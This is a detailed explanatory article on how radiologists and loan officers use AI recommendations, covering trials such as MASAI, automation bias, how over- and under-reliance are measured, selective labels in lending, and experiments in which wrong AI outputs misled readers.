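# Human oversight of AI decisions in radiology and lending

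## How AI advice reaches radiologists and loan officers

In human oversight of AI decisions, software produces a finding, a score or a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision. This is already routine in radiology and lending. Radiologists decide whether medical images show signs of disease, and loan officers decide whether the lender should grant applications for credit. Many of them now see an AI system's output before they decide, and their employers count on them to notice when it is wrong. How well they do this depends a good deal on when they see the output, what form it takes and what else they know about the case.

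### A mammogram in Sweden

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one mammogram from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish national screening programme that compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. After a radiographer took the X-rays, the program Transpara analysed them and gave the examination a risk score of 10. The scale runs from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all examinations at each step, so a 10 places the examination in the highest-risk tenth but does not mean that the woman has cancer.

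*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how radiologists used risk scores from AI software. One radiologist read the images if the score was 1 to 9, and two if it was 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start, both in the worklist (the queue of examinations waiting for a reader) and on the image monitor. They read the images once without any marks, and only then switched on the marks showing where the software had found something suspicious. When there were two readers, the second could see the first's assessment, and either could send the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. In one case, the software put a red circle around a small spiculated mass, a lump with spiky edges. The radiologists recalled the woman for further tests, which revealed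 an invasive cancer 5 millimetres across that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The radiologists made every recall decision, but the investigators had instructed them to recall the 1% of examinations with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

### A small-business loan in China

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a licensed lender in Zhejiang province that lends to small-business owners. An owner applies through the company's app, its website or a branch. A customer officer helps with the form and collects personal details and the business's financial statements. The lender's machine-learning model then combines these with more than 20,000 other variables from the central bank's credit registry, commercial data vendors and records of the applicant's consumption. The model produces a report that recommends whether to approve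 the loan, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The report includes all three even when it recommends denial, because the loan officer may approve the loan anyway.

The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who reads the report and then meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer makes the final decision, sets the terms, and must file a written rationale and any new information from the meeting. The officers' terms often differ substantially from the model's. For the approved loans in the study, the model recommended an average of 126,947 yuan at 18.15% interest for about 17 months, while the officers granted an average of 161,846 yuan at 14.51% for about 25 months.

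The Zhejiang loan officer has a complete recommendation, including the interest rate, before asking the applicant any questions. The Swedish radiologists, by contrast, looked at the images themselves before any mark appeared, although they already knew the score.

### Forms of use in radiology

MASAI combined two forms of advice that other systems keep separate. Its risk score stayed on the monitor throughout the reading, and its marks appeared after a first reading.

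In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 12 German screening sites where radiologists could choose, for each examination, whether to use AI-supported viewing software. The software includes what its makers call a safety net, which can show an alert only after the radiologist has read the examination. If the radiologist judges the examination unsuspicious but the model rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region outlined, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer.

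The same software also sorts the worklist. It tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as "normal" before anyone had opened them. Radiologists still read these images, but they took a median of 16 seconds, against 30 seconds for untagged examinations. Some of that gap must come from the tagged images being easier, and the reading times alone are not enough to tell whether radiologists also searched them less carefully. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of the tagged examinations to a consensus conference, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

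In emergency work, sorting usually means reordering the queue. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a hospital deployment in which software moved scans with suspected clots in the lung arteries to the front. The average time to a finished report for patients who did have clots fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. The most extreme form of sorting is automatic clearing, in which no radiologist reads the images the model considers normal. Eisemann and colleagues only calculated how this would have changed their results.

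Systems also differ in how many human readers remain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the published trials, describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which a single radiologist read with AI support, and a Swedish one, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that ScreenTrustCAD also tested the AI as a third reader whose results were hidden from the two radiologists. Examinations above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Hiding the AI's output keeps it from influencing the first two readings, but it can still influence the conference, where people must decide what to do with a case that only the AI flagged.

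Sensitivity is the percentage of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies. Specificity is the percentage of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published MASAI's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Many breast-imaging studies also use BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Radiologists use it to grade mammograms from 1 (negative) through 3 (probably benign) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), with 0 for an incomplete assessment and 6 for a cancer already confirmed by biopsy. In an example in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, a grade of 3 or more meant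 recall.

### Scores, cut-offs and overrides in lending

The lender's counterpart to the risk score is the credit score. It is based on an estimated probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay as agreed, which lenders often convert to a points scale where a higher score means lower risk. The Zhejiang company counts a borrower as in default once a payment is more than 10 days late, while many banks wait 90 days.

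A lender needs a cut-off to turn a probability of default into a decision. In a simplified calculation, the lender earns a margin *m* on each unit lent if the borrower repays and loses a share *l* of it if the borrower defaults. With a default probability *p*, the expected profit is (1 − *p*)*m* − *pl*, which is positive only when *p* is below *m*/(*m* + *l*). If the loss is 60%, reducing the margin from 10% to 5% lowers the cut-off from about 14% to just under 8%. The Zhejiang lender faced roughly this situation when Chinese regulators capped its interest rate at 24%. According to Chen and colleagues, the cap limited the model's ability to offset high risk with a higher rate, which was one reason the company brought loan officers back after two and a half years of fully automated lending.

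Estimates close to the cut-off are the most likely to fall on the wrong side of it, so some lenders set a referral band, a range of scores for which a person decides. A hypothetical lender might automatically approve applicants with less than a 5% chance of default, decline those above 20%, and send the rest to an officer. The Zhejiang company currently has no such band, since every application goes to an officer.

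An override is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation. A loan officer can approve an application that the model would reject, or reject one that it would approve. The Zhejiang company told Chen and colleagues that its officers sometimes approve loans the model has rejected but rarely reject loans it has approved, though they may change the terms. Overrides can also be partial. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a credit-scoring company to give half of a group of lenders a slider for building their own judgement into the machine's score.

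### How widespread the practice is

In the United Kingdom, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help radiologists identify features on scans. These figures come from a workforce census summarised in the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Because the census figures are for departments, one where a single radiologist occasionally uses one tool counts the same as one that runs AI on every scan. Surveys of individual radiologists vary widely. Deena Mousa, in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI. Lynn Antonopoulos reports for the Radiological Society of North America that 91% had used it in a network of 20 imaging centres with several years' experience of AI.

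The evidence for lending is much narrower. The Zhejiang company approved 28,198 loans in 2024 with loan officers seeing a model's recommendation, which shows that the arrangement works at volume in one firm, but not what share of loan officers elsewhere work this way. The firm's history also gives reason not to assume a steady move towards automation. Officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, the model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and the two have worked together since.

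### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is correct and departing from it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting correct advice.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, including one's own judgement, is one cause of over-reliance. People can also follow wrong advice without this bias. If a loan officer reads a favourable report, conducts a careful interview, hears nothing alarming and approves a borrower who later defaults, the officer has not ignored any contrary evidence. The idea came from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka found pilots in automated cockpits using automated cues instead of checking the instruments. They divided the pilots' mistakes into two kinds, and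 medical researchers later adopted this division.

An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation. A radiologist commits one by recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked her mammogram. A loan officer commits one by turning down a sound business because the report recommended denial, even though the owner had given a good explanation for the odd cash flow behind it. Of the 541 women the German radiologists recalled after accepting an alert, 337 had no cancer diagnosis, but not all of those recalls were errors of commission, because a recall only leads to more tests, and some harmless shadows warrant them.

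An error of omission is missing something because the AI did not flag it. For example, a loan officer might never ask about a lawsuit because the report did not mention one. Mousa describes a 2004 experiment in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and a second group read the same films without them. The group with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the other group found 68%, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of readers, but the pattern is what one would expect if doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

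Under-reliance leaves less evidence. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and each rejection was under-reliance if the woman had cancer at the spot the software had outlined. Loan officers sometimes openly express the attitude behind under-reliance, which researchers call algorithm aversion. One told Chen and colleagues that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview with the researchers behind a field experiment in lending, reports that too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Disagreement helped mainly where evaluators had noticed the algorithm contradicting itself.

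### What each professional knows, and when an error comes to light

The radiologist and the AI work largely from the same image, but the radiologist can add context. In MASAI, a woman could be recalled because she had reported a lump, regardless of the software's assessment of her mammogram. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages because of the bright streaks they leave on the scan, an error that anyone who knows about the operation can dismiss immediately. In most screening examinations, however, the radiologist has no such extra information and can only look at the same image again.

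A loan officer is in nearly the opposite position. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) separates the coded "hard" information in a loan file from the uncoded "soft" information that officers also use. The Zhejiang officers' notes record, for instance, whether the family would help with repayments, how the owner explained a lawsuit, and whether an existing client had recommended the applicant. The model had none of this information, and the officer cannot work through 20,000 variables, so the officer and the model each use evidence that the other cannot check. The officer therefore has better grounds than the radiologist for departing from a recommendation, but can also more easily excuse doing so on a hunch.

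The other difference is what happens after a mistake. In screening, a wrong recall comes to light when further tests find nothing, but a missed cancer takes longer. It may appear as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled one. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results came out more than three years later. The length of follow-up also affects how many cancers count as missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of mammograms from the British National Health Service, followed women for 39 months and put the sensitivity of the first human reader at 43.7%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading in MASAI. One reader will usually find fewer cancers than two, but a longer follow-up also adds cancers that were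 small or invisible at the time of screening.

A lender learns that an approval was a mistake when the borrower stops paying, often within months. It doesn't learn which rejections were mistakes, because rejected applicants never had a loan to repay. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. The Zhejiang company can't even keep the data of the applicants it rejected, because Chinese privacy rules forbid it.

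## How to measure over-reliance and under-reliance

Whether someone relied too much or too little on AI in a given case depends on what that person would have decided alone, what the AI advised, what the person finally decided and what the right answer was. Hospitals and lenders usually record the advice and the final decision. They often don't know what the person would have decided alone, and the right answer may take years to emerge, if it ever does.

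### Four kinds of case

Suppose a researcher does know all of this for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to recall a woman or grant a loan. In this invented example, the person alone would be right 800 times and the AI 900 times, but they make different mistakes:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right alone** | 740 | 60 |
| **Person wrong alone** | 160 | 40 |

The person and the AI disagree in 220 cases, and the final result in those depends on what the person does. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two rates for these disagreements. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, so a low percentage means under-reliance. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps the original answer when the person starts out right and the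 AI is wrong, so a low percentage means over-reliance.

Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the same two rates, also excludes them. If a radiologist and the software both classify a scan as normal, and the radiologist then reports it as normal, nobody can tell whether the radiologist followed their own judgement or the software's output.

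Call relative AI reliance *a* and relative self-reliance *s*. If people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, then

final accuracy = (740 + 160*a* + 60*s*) / 1,000.

If *a* is 75% and *s* is 50%, the person adopts 120 of the 160 correct suggestions and keeps 30 of the 60 correct answers that the AI contradicts. The total is 740 + 120 + 30 = 890 correct answers, which is 90 more than the person would get alone but 10 fewer than the AI would get alone.

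Complementarity means that person and AI together do better than either alone. Here that requires more than 900 correct decisions, and the pair could reach at most 960, because both are wrong in the other 40. By Schemmer and colleagues' formula, the person has to get more decisions right by rejecting wrong advice than he gets wrong by rejecting right advice. In this example that means 60*s* > 160(1 − *a*), where *s* is relative self-reliance and *a* is relative AI reliance. If relative AI reliance is 75%, the right-hand side is 40, so relative self-reliance has to exceed two thirds. If relative AI reliance fell to 60%, the person would get 64 decisions wrong by rejecting right advice, more than the 60 he could get right even if he always resisted wrong advice.

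Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal, but in both professions some are worse than others. Suppose the 30 AI decisions the officer corrected were approvals of bad loans, and the 40 he wrongly overturned were approvals of good ones. If each loan is for 100 yuan, the earlier figures of a 10% margin and a 60% loss on default mean that avoiding a bad loan saves 60 yuan and refusing a good one forgoes 10. The lender saves 1,800 yuan and forgoes 400, so it does better with the officer than with the AI alone, despite the lower accuracy. Radiologists address this problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, in effect using one table for people with the disease and another for people without it.

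### Why override and agreement rates mislead

In the example, the person overrides the AI 70 times, 30 times rightly and 40 times wrongly. Another person could also override it 70 times, but 60 times rightly and 10 times wrongly, and finish with 950 correct decisions instead of 890. The person and the AI together can therefore do worse than the AI alone, or much better, with the same override rate of 7%.

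Agreement rates have the same weakness, since both people end up agreeing with the AI in 930 cases. They also count agreement that the AI did not cause, because in 780 of the 1,000 cases the person would have given the AI's answer without seeing it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Someone who always knew whether she or the AI was right would override the AI 60 times and get 960 decisions right. If she had to override it 70 times, she would get 950. The person with 890 thus loses 10 correct decisions by overriding slightly too often and 60 by overriding in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. Nobody has perfect knowledge, so these figures overstate what better judgement could realistically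 gain. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious figure by grouping similar cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made participants follow the AI too readily. Participants did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have helped much.

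Researchers count over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used an older method that counts every final decision matching wrong advice as over-reliance, regardless of the person's first judgement. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a scheme that names each combination of first judgement, advice and final decision separately. In the 1,000-case example, the older method gives 70 instances of over-reliance, because it includes the 40 cases where the person's first judgement and the advice were both wrong as well as the 30 where the person gave up a right answer.

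In real data, agreement with wrong AI answers can be far more common than switching to them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. About 398 of the students' 2,550 final decisions in the session with AI matched an AI answer that was wrong according to the public image collection's labels. Yet the students switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times. In most decisions the study classed as over-reliance, they had already made the AI's mistake on their own.

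Combining over-reliance and under-reliance in a single score creates a different problem, because the score can improve when only one of them does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They rejected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations can even reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance when explanations included similar past cases than when they only listed the factors behind the advice, but lower relative self-reliance with the past cases than with no explanation.

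### Trust questionnaires

Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than an attitude, and notes that people also follow a system to save time or reduce their workload. A loan officer with a long queue may accept a recommendation he doesn't particularly trust.

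*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even perfectly correlated ratings would only predict how often someone follows the AI, which, as the 70 overrides showed, is a poor measure of quality. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants with more trust had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning that they accepted more good advice and more bad advice. A rise in trust scores could therefore accompany better or worse decisions.

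### Recording a first judgement

Researchers can find out directly what people would have decided alone by asking them before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments did this. However, asking first may change how much people rely on the advice, and some designers do it deliberately to reduce over-reliance.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, answering once before they saw advice and again afterward. When the advice came without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in only 30% of the cases where they had started out wrong. The researchers acknowledge that answering first may have made participants more attached to their answers than if they had seen the advice straight away.

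Baltay and colleagues found that their students were right 60.4% of the time both without AI and in their first answers in the AI session, before the advice appeared. So the extra steps of ticking off features and recording an answer did not by themselves make the students more accurate. We can't tell from this whether committing to an answer made them more reluctant to change it. Testing that would require a comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

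As an alternative, Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on decisions people made without AI, then using it to predict what someone would have decided in a new case. This would be difficult at the Zhejiang lender because its officers see the AI's report before they meet the applicant, so they make no independent first judgement. The officers decided alone until 2020, but the company cannot keep data on rejected applicants, so a model of their judgement would have only approvals to learn from.

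Some radiology systems record the radiologist's first judgement as part of ordinary work. The German safety net shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious, so every alert documents a disagreement. No alert appears when the radiologist finds an examination suspicious but the software does not flag it, so the alerts cannot show how often radiologists abandon a correct suspicion because of false reassurance from the AI. A randomised trial such as MASAI needs no first judgements because it compares one group of women with another. It can measure the overall effect of AI support, but not how often radiologists followed wrong advice.

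### Deciding who was right in radiology

A biopsy usually settles whether a spot is cancer, but doctors take one only if somebody found the spot suspicious. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives this as a medical example of selective labels, since only patients who had the test have a final diagnosis. The German alerts that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists accepted about 95% of the correct alerts if ten of the women behind the 1,156 rejected alerts had a cancer at the marked spot, and about 80% if 50 did.

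Follow-up can narrow this range, because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening. But a cancer found 20 months later may have been too small to see on the original mammogram, in which case the radiologist's decision to reject the alert was reasonable even if the AI turned out to be right. Someone has to review the original image to judge whether the cancer was visible.

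For many other conditions, no later event gives a clear answer, so researchers ask a panel of experts instead. Baltay and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the panel. They first scored their students against the image collection's original labels, and AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. Then a radiologist and two trainee radiologists graded the same 50 images without seeing those labels and placed 23 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the remaining 27, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

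Over-reliance, counted by the older method, fell from 15.6% of decisions to 7.8%, although the students' decisions were the same in both analyses. About half of the fall came from leaving out the doubtful images, and the rest came from relabelling five others. On three of those five, the AI had classified the knee as diseased and the panel now agreed, so 101 decisions changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. On the other two, the AI had classified the knee as healthy and the panel disagreed, so 51 decisions changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

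The panel's three members agreed poorly on the exact grade before discussion, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, so we can't conclude that the panel was right and the old labels wrong. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions changed between two expert standards. Their study used 50 images and untrained students, so the size of the change may not carry over to radiologists. Still, a study that reports over-reliance to a tenth of a percentage point should also report how often its experts disagreed.

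### Deciding who was right in lending

A panel can't determine whether an applicant would have repaid a loan, and the lender can observe repayment only for applicants it approves. If the model recommends denial and the officer approves the loan anyway, the lender can later see how the loan performed. One loan proves little, because a borrower with a 30% risk of default will usually repay, but the lender can compare groups of such loans. If the officer rejects an application, the lender can't check either the officer's decision or the model's advice.

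Over-reliance on a recommendation to approve shows up as a default, but over-reliance on a recommendation to deny goes unobserved because the rejected applicant has no loan to repay. The Zhejiang officers override mostly by approving loans the model would reject, so their employer can evaluate most of their overrides. It cannot tell how many good borrowers they turned away by following the model.

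Testing a credit model only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole, according to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Retraining on approved applicants can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* constructs a simple case in which the model accepts one type of applicant and all of them repay. Because each round of data contains only these repaid loans, retraining pushes the model as far toward favoring that type as its settings allow, regardless of whether the other applicants would have repaid.

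One response is to calculate a range instead of a single figure. Suppose officers reject 100 applicants whom the model wanted to approve. Without any assumptions, the lender can conclude only that between 0 and 100 of them would have defaulted. Now suppose the lender assumes that rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved applicants with the same scores. If 5% of those approved applicants defaulted, at least about five of the 100 would have defaulted. If the lender earns 10% on a repaid loan and loses 60% on a default, rejecting the 100 was profitable only if more than about 14 would have defaulted. Even the narrower range, from about 5 to 100, therefore doesn't show whether the rejections were profitable.

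*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the assumptions that would give a single figure. Approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded data must be equally likely to repay, and every type of applicant must have some chance of approval. The first assumption is hard to accept where officers also use soft information. At the Zhejiang company, it would imply that the officer learns nothing about repayment from the half-hour interview.

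*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines whether lending stays fair to different groups over time. The method fills in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions, then estimates how far those predictions distort the result. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a program given the true outcomes. A real lender couldn't repeat that check because it wouldn't have the true outcomes.

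Better data would help more than better statistics. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, accepting some extra defaults to learn how many of them repay. The Zhejiang company already has a milder version of this, because it assigns applications to officers at random. If some officers are more lenient than others, their additional loans show how often applicants whom a stricter colleague would have rejected repay.

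### What an enriched test set can show

Serious AI errors are rare in ordinary work. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a researcher needs about 1,700 mammograms to include one cancer that the AI missed. Most experiments therefore use an enriched test set, which contains far more disease or AI errors than ordinary practice. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was normally right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they chose the study's reviews so that it was right on only half. Baltay and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 35 correct answers out of 50.

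Testing people on cases with more AI errors than occur in ordinary practice is a good way to find out whether they can recognise wrong advice, or whether they do so more often with one interface than with another, but it can be very misleading about whether the AI helps overall. Suppose a researcher redraws the 1,000 cases from the earlier example so that the AI is wrong in half of them, while the person's two rates stay at 75% and 50%. Only the AI is right in about 89 cases, and only the person is right in 300. The person alone gets 711 right, the AI 500 and the pair 628. The AI's advice therefore lowers the person's score, whereas in ordinary practice the same advice and habits raised it from 800 to 890.

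A researcher can correct for this by applying the two rates to the mix of cases found in practice. The correction assumes that the rates stay the same, which is doubtful. People who see a wrong suggestion in every other case may become more suspicious than a radiologist who sees one a week, and they may look harder for disease if they notice that it is common in the test.

The choice of participants raises a similar difficulty, because 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used people without relevant expertise. Schemmer and colleagues' participants were right about only 55% of the reviews on their own, little better than guessing, so many of the correct first answers they gave up were probably lucky. A correct diagnosis that a radiologist gives up usually has a better basis. Experiments with experts have not settled the matter. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for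 Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found conflicting results on whether experts showed automation bias when the AI gave them a single recommendation.

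## How wrong AI findings change what radiologists see and report

A wrong AI output can lead a radiologist to a wrong report in two main ways. The radiologist can anchor on the software's mark or category, starting from it and adjusting too little. If the software marks nothing, the radiologist can also search less carefully, or dismiss something suspicious because the software did not flag it.

### Computer-aided detection

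Researchers saw both effects long before the current AI systems. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software, put prompts on suspicious parts of a mammogram. *The message matters*, a study of how such prompts affect cancer detection, summarises the older experiments. Prompts in the right place reduced missed cancers. When the software failed to highlight a cancer, or highlighted the wrong area, people missed more cancers than they did without the software. False prompts led them to recall more healthy women (the study cites Fenton and colleagues, among others). This line of research includes the 2004 experiment by Eugenio Alberdi that Mousa describes, in which specialists with prompts found fewer cancers than those without.

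American clinics had meanwhile widely adopted CAD. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. He blames this partly on how radiologists read alongside the software.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale and showed them a suggested category for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by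 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists gave the right category for two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, while the very experienced radiologists did so for five or six. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high. On the study's measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

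The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm of wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of right advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study doesn't show how they would have scored alone. If the inexperienced group would have graded 55% correctly alone, right advice raised their score by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 35. Some of the grading errors would also have made no difference to the patient. If a grade of 3 or more means recall, a woman whose mammogram should be a 4 goes for more tests even if it is graded 5, but a healthy woman whose mammogram is graded 3 instead of 2 goes for tests she did not need.

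AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment, led by Pesapane, that did include unaided readings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a working AI model, but the researchers had secretly moved 30% of its categories up or down by one step. When the radiologists saw an altered category before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). In another 180 readings, they judged the mammogram before seeing the altered category, and in 61 (33.9%) they switched from a correct judgement to the altered category. They had already examined the image, so a careless search cannot explain these switches.

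A radiologist may change a grade after seeing the AI's output without deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, why they revised their assessments. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the reasons were split fairly evenly among something they had overlooked that the AI pointed out, greater trust in the AI than in their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

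Wrong advice may also mislead physicians when it comes from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### False findings on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied what radiologists do when AI marks something harmless. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in artery walls that can burst, on MRI scans of 20 patients. On ten of the scans, a commercial AI program had marked at least one false aneurysm, usually a loop in a vessel or the slightly widened origin of a small branch.

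Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's marks and once without. In each session they had the marks for half the scans, so practice between the sessions should have affected readings with and without marks about equally. They were told to look at the marks before the original images. They rated each artery segment from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

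Three of the nine were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. They gave the falsely marked spots a rating of 1 in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 times without it. Three qualified general radiologists gave 18 ratings of 1 without the AI and 14 with it, a change that could be due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave 19 both times.

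The residents also had the most to gain from the program. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this difference could be due to chance. If a hospital hid the program's marks from its residents to protect them from false alarms, the residents would miss many more real aneurysms.

Aneurysms are rare, so false marks matter more in ordinary practice than the experiment's even split of cases suggests. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm and the software performs as well as Kim and colleagues assume from earlier research, it will falsely mark an aneurysm in about 16% of patients and correctly mark one in fewer than 2%.

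A mark can also affect the report even when the radiologist doubts it. Two participants said that in practice they would feel compelled to recommend follow-up for a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because they feared legal trouble. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. The experiment carried no legal risk and involved no referring doctors, which may be one reason the neuroradiologists' recommendations did not become more cautious.

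### Cancers the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the AI misses something, which the aneurysm study did not. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes, then assessed the same 60 with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The set had 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, 14 that it missed, 14 healthy cases with false marks and six healthy cases with no marks.

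On the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to five or six. The misses were real errors by a commercial product.

The readers' eyes also paused slightly less often when they viewed these cancer cases with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the undetected lesions to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. But pause frequency fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. The average may hide a larger change around the cancer itself, since one or two missing pauses there would hardly affect the figure for the whole examination. Or readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. Telling readers to search the whole breast would help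 if they had overlooked the cancer, but not if they had seen it and dismissed it.

### Why readers dismissed more false alarms

Median specificity on the 14 healthy cases with false marks rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, which means that a typical reader correctly cleared about three of the 14 women alone and five or six with AI. This is surprising because readers should have recalled more of these women with AI if the marks had acted as anchors.

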